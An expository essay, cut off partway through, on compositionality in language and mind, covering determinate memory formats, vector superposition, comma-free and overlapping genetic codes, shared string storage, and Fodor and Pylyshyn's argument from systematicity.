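# Compositionality and whether basic symbols may share memory

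## What compositionality, symbols and memory formats are

Compositionality is the principle that the meanings of an expression's parts and the way they combine determine the meaning of the whole. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example "the kitten sleeps quietly", which anyone who knows those four words and some English grammar can understand without having heard it before. Linguists and logicians developed the idea for languages. Philosophers of mind, and later neural network researchers, applied it to the representations inside a thinking or computing system. This raises the questions of where the parts are in memory and whether two of them may occupy the same place, which linguists can usually ignore.

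### The principle and its formal version

Early versions of the principle were too simple. In the fourteenth century, John Buridan held that a complex expression signifies the sum of what its non-logical terms signify (Pagin and Westerståhl, *Compositionality I*). But "All A's are B's" and "All B's are A's" have the same terms and different meanings, so meaning must also depend on how the terms are combined. The modern version, which scholars usually credit to the German logician Gottlob Frege, replaces the sum with a function of the parts' meanings and the way they are combined.

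A grammar, in this setting, is a stock of simple expressions plus rules that build larger expressions from smaller ones. Take "most dogs bark". One rule, α, joins "most" and "dog" into "most dogs", and a second rule, β, joins the result to "bark", so the whole has the derivation β(α(most, dog), bark). Write μ(e) for the meaning of an expression e. The language is compositional if every syntactic rule α has a partner r_α, an operation on meanings, such that

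μ(α(u₁, …, uₙ)) = r_α(μ(u₁), …, μ(uₙ)).

Applying r_α to the meanings of the parts gives the meaning of the whole. Because r_α takes only meanings as inputs, the spelling, sound and length of the parts can't affect the result.

This is equivalent to saying that swapping synonyms, expressions with the same meaning, never changes the meaning of the whole. If r_α exists, synonyms give it the same inputs, so the output stays the same, and the argument repeats at each level of a longer expression. Conversely, if swapping synonyms never changes the meaning of the whole, we can define r_α for given meanings by picking any expressions that have them, joining these by α, and taking the meaning of the result. A different pick would differ only by synonyms and would give the same answer, so r_α is well defined. For the proof, Pagin and Westerståhl also need to assume that the parts of a meaningful expression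 are themselves meaningful.

In arithmetic, for example, we can take the meaning of a numerical expression to be a number. Then "2 + 3" and "5" are synonyms, and (2 + 3) × 4 and 5 × 4 both equal 20. If we add a sign # that gives the number of symbols in the expression after it, #5 is 1, while #(2 + 3) is 3, not counting the brackets. Replacing an expression with its synonym now changes the value, so no operation on numbers alone can correspond to #, and the enlarged language is not compositional.

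*Compositionality* (2004), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the English example. If "book thief" and "biblioklept" are synonyms, then "book thieves steal" and "biblioklepts steal" must mean the same. Quotation marks behave like the sign #, since "biblioklept" has eleven letters and "book thief" has nine. Belief reports are a more serious problem. If a sentence's meaning were just its truth or falsity, replacing one true sentence with another after "Anna believes that" would never change whether the report is true, but plainly it can. Frege's solution was to give sentences in that position a different kind of meaning. Such solutions are nearly always available, and a theorist can make the principle trivially true if free to choose the syntax or the meanings.

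The formula also works in only one direction. You can't tell from the number 20 whether it came from 5 × 4 or 2 × 10. A system that answers questions about who chased whom must be able to recover the parts of a sentence from its representation of that sentence.

### Three things people call compositional

*Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (Duneau, 2025) distinguishes three things that can be called compositional. The first is a language, whose meanings may obey the formula above. The second is the inner structure of a model or a mind, which may build complex representations from constituents (parts with their own meanings). The third is a system's behaviour, which shows compositional generalisation if the system correctly handles new combinations of familiar parts. Duneau's version requires that a model which answers correctly on a suitable training set also answer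 correctly on everything that can be built from the same words and rules.

None of these guarantees the others. The phrase "better late than never" may be compositional in English even if a speaker recalls it as a block. Good behaviour can also have unexpected causes. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, cite a task from animal psychology in which an animal sees two items that are either the same or different and has to choose another pair related in the same way. Success seemed to show that the animal understood these relations, but later experiments found that some animals were responding to the amount of variety in a set of items, without reasoning about relations. Vegner and colleagues see a similar gap in machine learning. Many tests of neural networks take up a 1988 challenge from the philosopher Jerry Fodor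 and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who wrote about the structure of mental representations, but the tests measure only behaviour.

### Productivity and systematicity

The usual arguments for compositionality rest on two facts about speakers. The first is productivity, the ability to understand and produce an enormous range of sentences, most of them new, with a limited vocabulary and memory. A reader who has never met the word "lugubrious" needs someone to explain it, but can understand a new sentence made of known words without an explanation. If the meaning of a sentence follows from its words and grammar, knowing those is enough to understand it.

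Systematicity is a pattern in which sentences a person understands. Someone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Someone who understands "the dog is asleep" and "the cat is awake" also understands "the dog is awake". Compositionality accounts for this because the new sentence combines the same constituents by the same rule, and each constituent contributes what it did before.

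Both arguments are inferences to the best explanation, so a rival explanation weakens them. A mind could still understand new sentences if it computed their meanings partly from the words themselves, and not only from what the words mean. Some of the facts to be explained are also uncertain. For example, some people who understand "within an hour" and "without a watch" may not understand "within a watch". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a more recent challenge from large language models, which handle new sentences fluently. If they do so without composing meanings, then fluency with new sentences is weaker evidence that people compose meanings.

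### Types, tokens, cells and formats

Before asking where the parts are, we need to say what counts as a part. Liebesman, in *Types and Tokens*, describes a note to a daughter: "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" The note contains two words if we count types ("remember" and "homework") and four if we count tokens, the particular inscriptions on the paper. Similarly, the letter type A can appear in thousands of words because each word has its own token of it. Whether two words could share a single token is a separate question.

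A Turing machine, the abstract computer that the theory of computing is based on, stores symbol tokens on a tape divided into cells, with one token in each cell. *A Distributed Extension of the Turing Machine* (Pineda, 2018) distinguishes between the physical medium (the cells), the strings of symbols in the cells, and the concepts that human interpreters assign to the strings. A string that expresses one basic concept is a word. The word "cat" fills three cells, and its letters mean nothing on their own.

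A format is the set of conventions for holding information in a medium. It specifies the medium's cells, its alphabet, and how to read and interpret them. Pineda calls a format determinate when no cell or symbol token belongs to more than one basic word. Ordinary text is determinate, but a crossword is not, because one square can belong to both an across word and a down word.

### Local and distributed representation

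Neural networks have units instead of cells. A unit is a simple element, loosely modelled on a nerve cell, whose level of activity depends on its connections to other units. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) contrasted two ways of using units. A local representation gives each entity its own unit. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many entities. Pineda counts a concept as local if its block of memory belongs to it alone, however large the block is. A word on a Turing machine's tape is therefore local even though it fills several cells.

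Overlap between patterns can be useful. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. Learning changes the connections from the units that are active for "chimpanzee". The pattern for "gorilla" is similar and uses many of the same units, so the network's predictions about gorillas change too. With one unit per animal, the gorilla's connections would stay the same. When learning about one item changes predictions about an unrelated item, the effect is unwanted and is called interference.

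Hinton and colleagues also saw a difficulty in the example. "Chimpanzees like onions" requires the network to hold "chimpanzee" and "onion" at once, which is hard if they are alternative patterns over the same units. Their simple remedy was to use one group of units for the agent and another for the patient, the thing acted on. In later terminology, agent and patient are roles, and chimpanzees and onions are the fillers that occupy them. The fillers in this scheme are distributed, but each role has its own memory, so two fillers use the same units only at different times.

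### Vectors, and two senses of "superposition"

A network can also hold two patterns on the same units at once by adding them. To see when this works, we can start with a network of only two units. Its state is a pair of numbers, or vector, which we can draw as an arrow on paper, with the first number as the distance to the right and the second as the distance upwards. The network's activation space is the set of all possible arrows. It has one dimension for each unit, so this network's space has two dimensions and a thousand-unit network's would have a thousand.

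Two arrows are orthogonal, meaning they meet at a right angle, if their dot product, (a, b) · (c, d) = ac + bd, is zero. If "cat" is (1, 0) and "dog" is (0, 1), their sum is (1, 1). The dot product of the sum with "cat" measures how much "cat" it contains, which is 1. The dot product with "dog" is also 1. This is a local code, since the first unit is for cats and the second for dogs.

Rotating both arrows by the same angle can turn "cat" into (0.6, 0.8) and "dog" into (−0.8, 0.6). Each unit now takes part in both concepts. The sum is (−0.2, 1.4), and neither number on its own corresponds to one concept. But the dot product of the sum with "cat" is −0.12 + 1.12 = 1, and with "dog" it is 0.16 + 0.84 = 1, as before. Concepts can therefore share every unit and still have perpendicular directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with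 a rotation of 45 degrees.

A third orthogonal direction will not fit on the sheet. The most even arrangement of three arrows of length 1 puts them 120 degrees apart, so any two have a dot product of −½. If only the first item is present, the readings for the other two are −½ when they should be 0. This kind of error, in which one item disturbs the reading of another over the same units, is called crosstalk. Treating negative readings as zero removes it in this case. But if all three items are present at equal strength, the arrows add up to zero, which is the same as an empty memory.

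"Superposition" has two senses in this literature. The older sense is storing several items over the same units, for example by adding their vectors. *Distributed Representation* (1989), a University of Pittsburgh dissertation, treats "multiple contents represented over the same space" as the essence of distributed representation. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, uses the word for a similar idea, the hypothesis that the representations of separate concepts add up to represent their joint meaning.

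The newer sense of "superposition" comes from interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside trained networks. Researchers in that field use "feature" for a property that a network represents, such as "is written in French", and usually take a feature to be a direction in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses "superposition" to mean that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) classes this as a subtype of distributed representation. Here "superposition" alone refers to the older, wider sense, and "overcomplete superposition" refers to the newer one.

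Either sense can apply without the other. The sum of "cat" and "dog" is a superposition, but it is not overcomplete, because two directions fit into two dimensions. The three arrows at 120 degrees are overcomplete even when only one is active and there is nothing to add. Both senses can apply to colour. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) pictures red and blue as the two axes of a plane, so that purple, at (1, 1), is a superposition of red and blue. If the network also has to treat purple as a separate feature, there are three features in two dimensions, and (1, 1) could represent one purple thing or a red thing next to a blue one.

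Vector addition also loses sentence structure, as Buridan's sum does. The vectors for "John", "loves" and "Mary" have the same total whether John loves Mary or Mary loves John. A scheme that stores sentences by superposition therefore has to join each filler (such as "John") to its role (such as the one who loves) before adding the vectors, a step called binding.

### The point in dispute

Suppose a system represents "cats chase mice". All sides agree that the meaning of the whole should depend on "cats", "chase" and "mice", and on which animals do the chasing. They disagree about what this requires of memory.

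Pineda ties compositionality to a determinate format. The three words have separate cells, and one can erase or move any of them without damaging the rest. Fodor's condition, as Pagin and Westerståhl summarize it, is that one mental concept is a constituent of another just in case a token of the first occurs whenever a token of the second does. By itself, that wording does not rule out two constituents sharing cells.

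Van Gelder, who defended neural network models against Fodor and Pylyshyn, set a weaker requirement for compositionality. Van Gelder distinguished concatenative compositionality, in which the whole contains tokens of its parts, from merely functional compositionality, in which reliable processes build the whole from its parts and recover the parts from it. On the functional view, a single vector could represent "cats chase mice" without containing a token of "cats", as long as some general operation on the vector recovers "cats" as the chasers.

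## The requirement that symbols do not share memory

Turing's machine reads and writes one symbol at a time, following a fixed table of rules. Pineda argues that this model tacitly assumes a determinate format. If sᵢ is a symbol token and w_j is a word to which it belongs, then

sᵢ ∈ w_j implies sᵢ ∉ w_k for every k ≠ j.

Suppose the tape holds "cats chase mice", with one letter or blank in each cell. Each word has its own token of the letter "c", so the tape satisfies the condition. The tokens in "cats" also belong to the whole sentence. Pineda allows this because the condition applies only to basic words, and a sentence is a composite that uses the cells of its constituents.

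The condition therefore depends on concepts as well as on cells and strings, because we can't tell which strings are basic words without knowing which of them have a meaning. Pineda compares words to atoms and letters to subatomic particles. If part of a word has a meaning, as the plural "s" in "cats" does, that part is an atom and the larger word is a composite.

### What a determinate format makes possible

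In a determinate format, one builds a sentence by placing words side by side, and each word contributes its own meaning. Pineda calls a word together with its concept a "capsule". The capsules for "cats" and "mice" share no cells, so nothing about their storage connects them, and the sentence needs another word, "chase", to express how the animals are related. Someone who knows the grammar can also take the sentence apart and recover its words.

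The other advantage is in editing, since erasing or moving one word leaves the others unchanged. Pineda likens this kind of memory to a chest of drawers, in which a person can empty one drawer without disturbing the rest. The main memory of an ordinary computer works this way, with an address for each location.

Pineda pairs determinacy with a second property, information conservation. The symbol that the machine writes in a cell is the symbol it will find there on its next visit, and the table of rules stays the same throughout the computation. This is a generous sense of "conservation", because it excludes only losses that nobody programmed and doesn't require the computation to be reversible. When a machine replaces "5 × 4" with "20", nobody could recover the factors from the final tape, but Pineda counts this as transforming information because erasing is one of the steps of the program.

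Determinacy does not require everything about the machine to be fixed in advance. The rules of a non-deterministic machine may allow several next steps from the same state, and a sentence on the tape may be ambiguous, like one that contains the word "bank". In both cases each token still belongs to only one word.

### A crossword as the contrast

A crossword violates the condition wherever two words cross. Here "CAT" runs across and "TEN" runs down from its last letter:

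```
C A T
    E
    N
```

Together, the two words have six letters but fill only five squares, because they share the "T". Blanking the three squares of "TEN" erases it but leaves only "CA" and a gap where "CAT" was. Someone who sees only the result can't tell whether the word was "CAB", "CAN", "CAP", "CAR" or "CAT". This is a loss in Pineda's sense, because carrying out the instruction to erase "TEN" also damaged "CAT".

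We could leave the T in place and blank only the E and the N. This preserves "CAT", but it also leaves part of "TEN", and whoever does the erasing has to know that the T is also part of another word. Overwriting can be worse than erasing. If we change "TEN" to "PEN", "CAT" becomes "CAP", which is also a word, so nothing in the grid shows the error.

Crossing also restricts which words can appear together. On a tape, any three-letter word can follow "CAT", but in this grid the down word has to begin with T.

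Pineda sees some value in overlap, because a shared square relates two words without using a third. Pineda defines a distributed representation as one whose format lacks determinacy, and builds an extended Turing machine that uses such a format. With overlap, however, the basic units are no longer independent, and it is harder to take a whole apart into its pieces.

The definition has the odd consequence that the same hardware can satisfy the condition or violate it, depending on what we take the basic words to be. Pineda (2019) argues in *The Mode of Computing* that a neural network running on an ordinary computer only simulates overlap, because the computer stores every number in its own place. For example, the rotated vectors for "cat" and "dog" summed to (−0.2, 1.4), and a computer would keep −0.2 and 1.4 in separate cells. That memory is determinate if the basic words are numerals, but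 not if they are the patterns for "cat" and "dog", because both patterns contribute to both numbers.

### Goodman's conditions on a notation

In *Languages of Art* (1968), the philosopher Nelson Goodman set out a condition that sounds almost the same as Pineda's. He wanted to know how something like a musical score can identify a work exactly, so that any correct copy of the score is as good as the original. For Goodman, a character is a class of marks, such as all the written a's, so it corresponds to a symbol type. His first requirement, disjointness, is that no mark belongs to more than one character. If one mark could count as both an "a" and a "d", a chain of faithful copies could begin with an "a" and end with a "d".

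Goodman's second requirement is finite differentiation. Given two characters and a mark that doesn't belong to both, it must be possible in principle to rule out at least one of them. Suppose that straight lines count as different characters whenever their lengths differ at all. Every line then belongs to exactly one character, but no measurement is precise enough to determine which. Turing argued similarly for a finite alphabet in 1936, because among infinitely many symbols some would be almost indistinguishable. Goodman's other three requirements concern what the characters stand for. Each character must have the same reference wherever it occurs, no two may share any referent, and it must be possible to tell which character an object goes with. English doesn't meet these requirements. For example, "doctor" and "parent" can refer to the same person.

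Disjointness is about types, while Pineda's condition is about tokens, and a format can satisfy either one without the other. The T in the crossword is part of two words but belongs to only one character, so the grid is disjoint at the level of letters. The reverse is true of pages typed on many old typewriters, where one key served for both the numeral 1 and the small letter l. Each character on such a page has its own space and no two words overlap, but a single mark can count as a letter or a numeral.

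Disjointness makes copying reliable because it determines which symbol a mark is a copy of, while determinacy lets us edit one word without changing the others. Turing's machine meets both conditions, since each cell holds one symbol from a finite alphabet and each symbol token belongs to one word.

### Why separate cells are not enough

Even when no two words share a cell, a reader may not know where one word ends and the next begins. Suppose a robot understands three commands: 0 for "stop", 01 for "right" and 10 for "left". The string 010 could be 0 followed by 10, "stop, then left", or 01 followed by 0, "right, then stop". In both readings, each cell belongs to only one word.

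The condition only makes sense once something has settled which words are on the tape. If every possible reading counts, the string violates the condition, because its middle cell belongs to 01 on one reading and to 10 on the other. But then ordinary text violates it too, because "together" contains "to", "get" and "her". Pineda's tape has blanks between words to settle this, although Pineda calls them a contingent typographic convention. Blanks are contingent, since there are other ways to mark off words, but a format needs one of them.

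A code is uniquely decodable if every string of code words can be split into code words in only one way. One way to ensure this is to make the code prefix-free, which means that no code word is the beginning of another. If "stop" is 0, "left" is 10 and "right" is 11, someone reading from left to right knows that a word is complete as soon as it matches one on the list, so 010 can only mean "stop, then left". These words are no longer than the old ones, so removing the ambiguity takes no extra memory in this case.

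A prefix-free code is always uniquely decodable, but other codes can be too. The code 0, 01, 11 is uniquely decodable although 0 is the beginning of 01. When a 0 comes before a run of ones, the reader has to count to the end of the run, which may be long, to identify the first word. It is 0 if the number of ones is even and 01 if it is odd.

A reader of any of these codes still has to start in the right place. Biologists faced this problem in the 1950s. A gene is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called bases, whose order determines the order of the amino acids in a protein. There are about twenty kinds of amino acid, and pairs of bases give only 16 combinations, so three bases per amino acid seemed the natural guess. But a chain with no spaces can be divided into threes starting from the first, second or third base. In *Comma-less Codes*, Crick, Griffith and Orgel (1956) asked whether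 the choice of triplets alone could show which division was correct. They supposed that some triplets make sense and the rest are nonsense, and that any triplet straddling two sense triplets is nonsense.

This requirement reduces the 64 possible triplets to at most 20. AAA can't make sense, since two in a row would give AAAAAA, which also contains AAA at the wrong positions. The same applies to the other three triplets made of a single letter, which leaves 60. If ABC makes sense, then ABCABC must be a possible message, and it contains BCA and CAB, so those must be nonsense. The 60 triplets fall into 20 sets of three rotations, and each set can contain at most one triplet that makes sense. *Comma-Free Codes* (1958) generalises this limit to words of any length over any alphabet.

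Crick and colleagues also showed that 20 is achievable. Calling the bases A, B, C and D, they allowed every triplet whose second letter is later in the alphabet than its first and whose third letter is no later than its second, such as ABA or BCA. When two of these triplets are side by side, no triplet that overlaps both is allowed. One that starts at the second letter of the first triplet begins with that triplet's last two letters, so its second letter is no later than its first. One that starts at the third letter ends with the first two letters of the next triplet, so its third letter is later than its second.

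The match with the number of amino acids was a coincidence. *The Roots of Bioinformatics* (Searls, 2010) describes the idea as appealing and "dead wrong". Cells start at a definite point and count off bases in threes, an option that Crick and colleagues had mentioned but set aside for lack of evidence. Losing a single base therefore changes how all the bases after it are grouped. Macmillan's *The Genetic Code Is Nonoverlapping*, a textbook chapter, contrasts this with an imaginary code with commas, in which the next comma would restore the correct reading.

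Francis Crick, Leslie Barnett, Sydney Brenner and Richard Watts-Tobin used this effect in 1961 to find the length of the words. They worked with mutations that insert or delete bases in a gene of a virus that infects bacteria. A single such mutation disabled the gene. Adding a second of the opposite type nearby restored it, because the gene was then misread only between the two, in a part that could tolerate errors. Combining three mutations of the same type also restored the gene, which suggested that each word has three bases.

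*Revisiting a Breathtaking Publication in the History of Molecular Biology* (Losick, 2025) rechecks that inference against DNA sequences that other researchers published in 1987. The 1961 team had grouped the mutation FC1 with the deletions, but it was an insertion of two bases. One of the triple combinations contained FC1 and two deletions of one base each. Since 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, that combination would have restored the correct reading whether the words had three, four or five bases. But the team had also combined FC1 with a mutation that inserts one base, and the gene worked again with three extra bases, as expected if words are three bases long. The conclusion was therefore right, though the evidence usually given for it was weaker than it had seemed.

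The words of a gene have separate tokens, but deleting one base can still spoil hundreds of them. Pineda's tape avoids this because erasing a word blanks its cells and leaves every other word where it was. This protection comes from having both separate cells and fixed word boundaries.

### How overlap limits which words can follow which

Some early proposals for the genetic code had overlapping words. Stegmann (2015), in *‘Genetic Coding’ Reconsidered*, distinguishes overlapping from non-overlapping schemes in terms very close to Pineda's. In a non-overlapping scheme, each token base belongs to only one unit, whereas in an overlapping scheme, the A in the unit CGA would also be part of the next unit, GAT. The physicist George Gamow proposed the first overlapping scheme after noticing diamond-shaped pockets in the double helix. *From chemical metabolism to life* reports that these pockets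 came in 20 types, one for each amino acid, and that neighbouring pockets shared bases.

Crick found that Gamow's scheme didn't fit the known proteins, but some other assignment of overlapping triplets to amino acids might have fit. There were too many assignments to check one by one, so Brenner looked for an argument that would cover them all.

In a 1994 Web of Stories interview, Brenner described the first version. If each triplet starts one base after the previous one, two neighbouring amino acids depend on only four bases. Four bases can form 4⁴ = 256 sequences, but twenty amino acids can form 20² = 400 ordered pairs, so at least 144 pairs could never occur in any protein. Biologists in the 1950s knew too few protein sequences to check whether all 400 occurred, but Brenner treated the known ones as a random sample and calculated that so many forbidden pairs were unlikely.

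Brenner's 1957 proof replaced the statistics with a count of neighbours. The encyclopedia entry *Brenner, Sydney (1927- )* gives the example of AAA, which can be followed only by AAA, AAC, AAG or AAT because the next triplet has to begin with AA. Any triplet can likewise have only four different successors and four different predecessors. An amino acid that is followed by nine others in known proteins must therefore have at least three triplets, since two would allow only eight successors. Project Biodiversify's *Dr. Sydney Brenner* (2020), a set of teaching notes, explains that Brenner used a table of known neighbours to find the minimum for each amino acid, and that the total was more than the 64 triplets available. If every amino acid could follow every other, each would need five triplets, or 100 in all.

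The proof assumed that all organisms use the same code, because the sequences came from different species. Separate evidence came from the tobacco mosaic virus. Wittmann, and independently Tsugita and Fraenkel-Conrat, altered bases in the virus's genetic material with nitrous acid. If the triplets overlapped, altering one base would usually change three adjacent amino acids. They usually found only one changed amino acid, and when they found two, the two were not adjacent.

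Brenner's argument applies beyond chemistry because, when neighbouring words share cells, choosing one word restricts the choice of the next. Such a memory might be able to hold "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John", which would be a failure of systematicity. For anyone who wants to recombine parts freely, this is a better reason to avoid overlap than the inconvenience of erasing.

The strength of the restriction depends on how much the words share and how many words there are. If neighbouring triplets shared one base instead of the two in Gamow's code, each triplet would have 16 possible successors, and two triplets per amino acid would be enough to allow all 20 neighbours. The 20 amino acids would then need 40 triplets, fewer than the 64 available, so Brenner's count would not rule out such a code. The argument also does not carry over directly to vectors, because a network can hold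 either, both or neither of the rotated patterns for "cat" and "dog", even though they share both of their units.

### Why separate cells are not strictly necessary

Although the triplets within a gene don't overlap, two genes can occupy the same stretch of bases. For example, the sequence AUGGCUC read from the first base gives the triplets AUG and GCU, which code for the amino acids methionine and alanine. Read from the second base, it gives UGG and CUC, which code for tryptophan and leucine. Five of the seven bases belong to two triplets at once, but both messages are unambiguous to a reader who knows where to start.

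Viruses make use of this possibility. *Biological factors in the synthetic construction of overlapping genes* also reports growing evidence of it in bacteria and in mammals, including humans. Overlap is easier because several triplets often stand for the same amino acid, so a base can sometimes change to suit one gene without affecting the other. Opuu, Silvert and Simonson (2017), in *Computational design of fully overlapping coding schemes for protein pairs and triplets*, tested how far this freedom goes. They took 500 × 500 pairs of protein segments and had a computer look for a sequence that would encode modified versions of both, with the shorter one entirely inside the longer. For 16% of the pairs, both modified versions still resembled the natural proteins so closely that the match would almost never arise by chance. So overlap is often feasible, but the researchers had to modify the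 proteins to make them fit.

Symbols in a computer program can share memory without such a compromise. A program written in C stores a piece of text as a row of characters with an end marker, and refers to it by the address of its first character. If a program uses both "kitten" and "ten", the software that prepares it for running may store only "kitten" and use the address of its fourth character as the address of "ten". Sharing reduces the memory needed for the two words from eleven cells to seven. The letters t, e and n are then tokens in two basic words with unrelated meanings, which Pineda's condition forbids. Yet the program can print either word, look up what it means and combine it with others just as it could if the words were stored separately.

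If "kitten" and "ten" share memory and a programmer changes "ten" to "six" in place, "kitten" becomes "kitsix". The rules of C deal with this by not guaranteeing what happens if a program tries to modify a text constant.

Larger structures often share parts in the same way. A program might represent "Anna owns the black cat" and "Ben fed the black cat" as two records that both point to one stored copy of "the black cat". Pineda's condition allows this, since the sharing is between composites, but it carries the same danger. If someone corrects "black" to "white" in Ben's sentence, Anna's sentence changes too, which is useful if both sentences are about the same cat but otherwise an error. Some programming languages avoid this by never changing stored data, so a correction always creates a new phrase. Some programs instead let two structures share a part until one needs to change it, and then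 make a separate copy.

A compositional system therefore doesn't need separate memory cells for every basic word, provided that it controls what gets overwritten. A defender of determinacy can still reply, with good reason, that the addresses of "kitten" and "ten" don't overlap, and that a program that lost one of them could no longer find where that word begins. Similarly, a biological cell can read two genes from one stretch of bases only because each gene has its own starting point. But a defender who replies this way is making a weaker claim, that something which picks out each word needs its own memory, even if the word itself doesn't.

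## The case that the parts must be present in the whole

The best-known argument for symbols in the mind comes from Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They ask whether a complex representation must contain representations of its parts, not whether two symbols may share a cell. They compare two machines that both infer A from "A and B".

Two machines can infer "A" from "A and B". The first is a network with a node for each, where activity in the "A and B" node excites the "A" node. The second is a simple Turing machine that writes P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on its tape. The expression on the tape contains a token of "A", which the Turing machine uses. The same rule takes it from "(A or B) and C" to "A or B", while the network would need new nodes and a new connection to do this. The network's node for "A and B" has no part that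 means A. Its label looks complex to people reading the diagram, but changing the label would not affect how the network runs.

Fodor and Pylyshyn call an architecture classical if its complex representations have constituents and its processes respond to how those constituents are arranged. They mean this literally, so the relation between "A" and "A and B" must correspond to a physical relation in the brain, and that physical relation must help cause what the brain does next. Connectionists, who model the mind as a neural network, recognised only one basic relation between nodes, in which activity in one affects activity in another.

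Spreading a node over many units doesn't give it constituents. A pattern over a thousand units has a thousand parts, but a part without a meaning of its own is not a constituent. Even a part with a meaning may not be a constituent. For example, a network might represent a cup partly by a unit for "has a handle", but having a handle belongs to the definition of a cup, whereas "Mary" is a piece of the sentence "John loves Mary".

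### The argument from systematicity

The argument starts from the claim that thought is systematic. A tourist who has memorised a phrase book may be able to say that the station is behind the hotel but not that the hotel is behind the station. Native speakers don't have gaps like this, and if understanding a sentence involves thinking the thought it expresses, their thinking doesn't either. Fodor and Pylyshyn extend the claim to inference, since anyone who can infer P from "P and Q and R" can also infer it from "P and Q". They also extend it to animals, arguing that it would be odd if an animal could learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle but could never learn the reverse. They offered the claim about animals as a conjecture and had no experiment to support it.

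They then argue that the architecture of the mind has to explain this pattern. A modeller can build a network that has a node for "Mary loves John" whenever it has one for "John loves Mary", but could just as easily build a network with only one of the two nodes. Training has the same weakness, because a network may learn both sentences only because its examples happened to cover both. So a connectionist can describe a systematic mind without explaining why there are no unsystematic ones.

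A classical architecture seems to explain this. A rule that allows any noun phrase on either side of "loves" produces both sentences, and a process that responds to constituent structure can handle both. The connectionist models of the time had no constituents, so Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level that psychology describes.

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, rejected the premise about existing models. They pointed to numerous attempts to put structured representations into neural networks, and inferred that the two camps could not be disagreeing about structure. But Fodor and Pylyshyn had considered one such attempt, and their criticism of it is the most concrete part of their case.

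### Why a set of active concepts is not enough

A network that represents a thought by activating one unit for each concept in it cannot distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John", because both activate the same three units. A plain sum of vectors has the same problem.

Giving each person one unit as agent and another as patient distinguishes the two sentences, but it doesn't record which people go with which verb. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" activates six units, which stand for John and Bill as agents, Mary and Sally as patients, loving, and hating. "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" activates the same six, so the active units don't show whether Mary is loved or hated.

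Adding still more specific units, such as one for John as the lover of Mary, would make the number of units grow with the number of possible thoughts instead of the number of concepts. In *Compositionality and Biologically Plausible Models*, Stewart and Eliasmith calculated how many groups of neurons LISA would need, a later model that gives each proposition its own group. With 4,000 nouns and 2,000 verbs, there are 4,000 × 4,000 × 2,000 = 32 billion propositions of the form "dogs chase cats", not counting thoughts about other thoughts, such as "Tom thinks that dogs chase cats". The human brain has about 100 billion neurons in all.

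Even with unlimited neurons, the units for the parts would be the same in "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" and "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary". Systematicity would also remain unexplained, because the units for John as agent and John as patient have nothing in common except the name we give them. Fodor and Pylyshyn saw only one solution, to give these units an inner structure, which would make the system classical.

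The argument rules out any scheme in which the representation of John-as-agent is a primitive, but not schemes that compute it from a vector for "John" and a vector for "agent", as the binding schemes of the following years did.

### The dilemma

Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that a network could process symbols. Engineers can build a Turing machine out of simple units, and an ordinary computer is itself a network of parts that pass signals. This leaves connectionists with a dilemma. If a network has no constituents, it doesn't explain systematicity. If it has constituents and processes that respond to them, it implements a symbol system. In that case, the theory of the symbol system provides the psychological explanation, and the network matters to psychology about as much as biochemistry does.

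Stewart and Eliasmith answer both halves of the dilemma. They argue that learning how neurons implement symbols would be valuable because brain recordings could then count for or against the classical theory. They also think a third kind of system is possible, one that handles new combinations well without containing an explicit representation of each component, and whose combinations are slightly inaccurate by design. Whether the dilemma is sound therefore depends on what counts as containing a part, which is why Fodor and McLaughlin attacked tensor product representations on that point in 1990.

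### Two demands on a constituent

One condition, from Fodor, is that a token of the constituent must occur whenever a token of the whole does. The reason is that a process can be causally affected only by what is present. A part that another process could reconstruct, but hasn't yet, can't guide anything.

Fodor and Pylyshyn give a recursive rule for how expressions correspond to brain states. If F(P) is the physical state that encodes P, then

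F(P and Q) = B(F(P), F(Q)),

where B is some fixed physical relation between the two states. For "(A and B) and C", the rule applies once to join A and B and again to join the result to C. Writing symbols side by side on a tape is one example of such a relation. Like Fodor's condition, the rule doesn't require separate places for P and Q, so it is weaker than Pineda's determinacy. It is less clear whether two patterns are both still there after a network has added them together.

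A constituent must also make approximately the same contribution in every context. Its presence alone is not enough, since a token of "ten" occurs whenever "kitten" does and contributes nothing to its meaning. Turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. This inference is valid only if "slower than" picks out the same relation throughout. Two relations that are merely both transitive would not make it valid. "Furrier than" is transitive too, but nothing about the speed of turtles follows from rabbits being furrier than Ferraris.

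The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky had denied that networks need to meet this demand. He expected the representation of coffee to differ between "can with coffee", "tree with coffee" and "man with coffee", with only a family resemblance among them. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that where words do change their meaning with context, systematicity disappears. Knowing "kick" and "bucket" doesn't help someone understand "kicked the bucket" as a remark about a death, and the idiomatic meaning is lost in "kicked over the bucket". This is a good reply to wholesale context dependence, but their own principle requires only that a word make "approximately" the same contribution in each context, and they don't say how much variation would undermine systematicity.

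### The problem of two

The linguist Ray Jackendoff posed a different difficulty in 2002 with the sentence "The little star's beside a big star". It contains two tokens of the type "star", one little and one big. Van der Velde and de Kamps explain in *Neural blackboard architectures of combinatorial structures in cognition* that if a brain has one group of neurons for each word, the second "star" only reactivates the group that the first one activated. Both adjectives then become attached to that group, as if the sentence were about one star that was both little and big.

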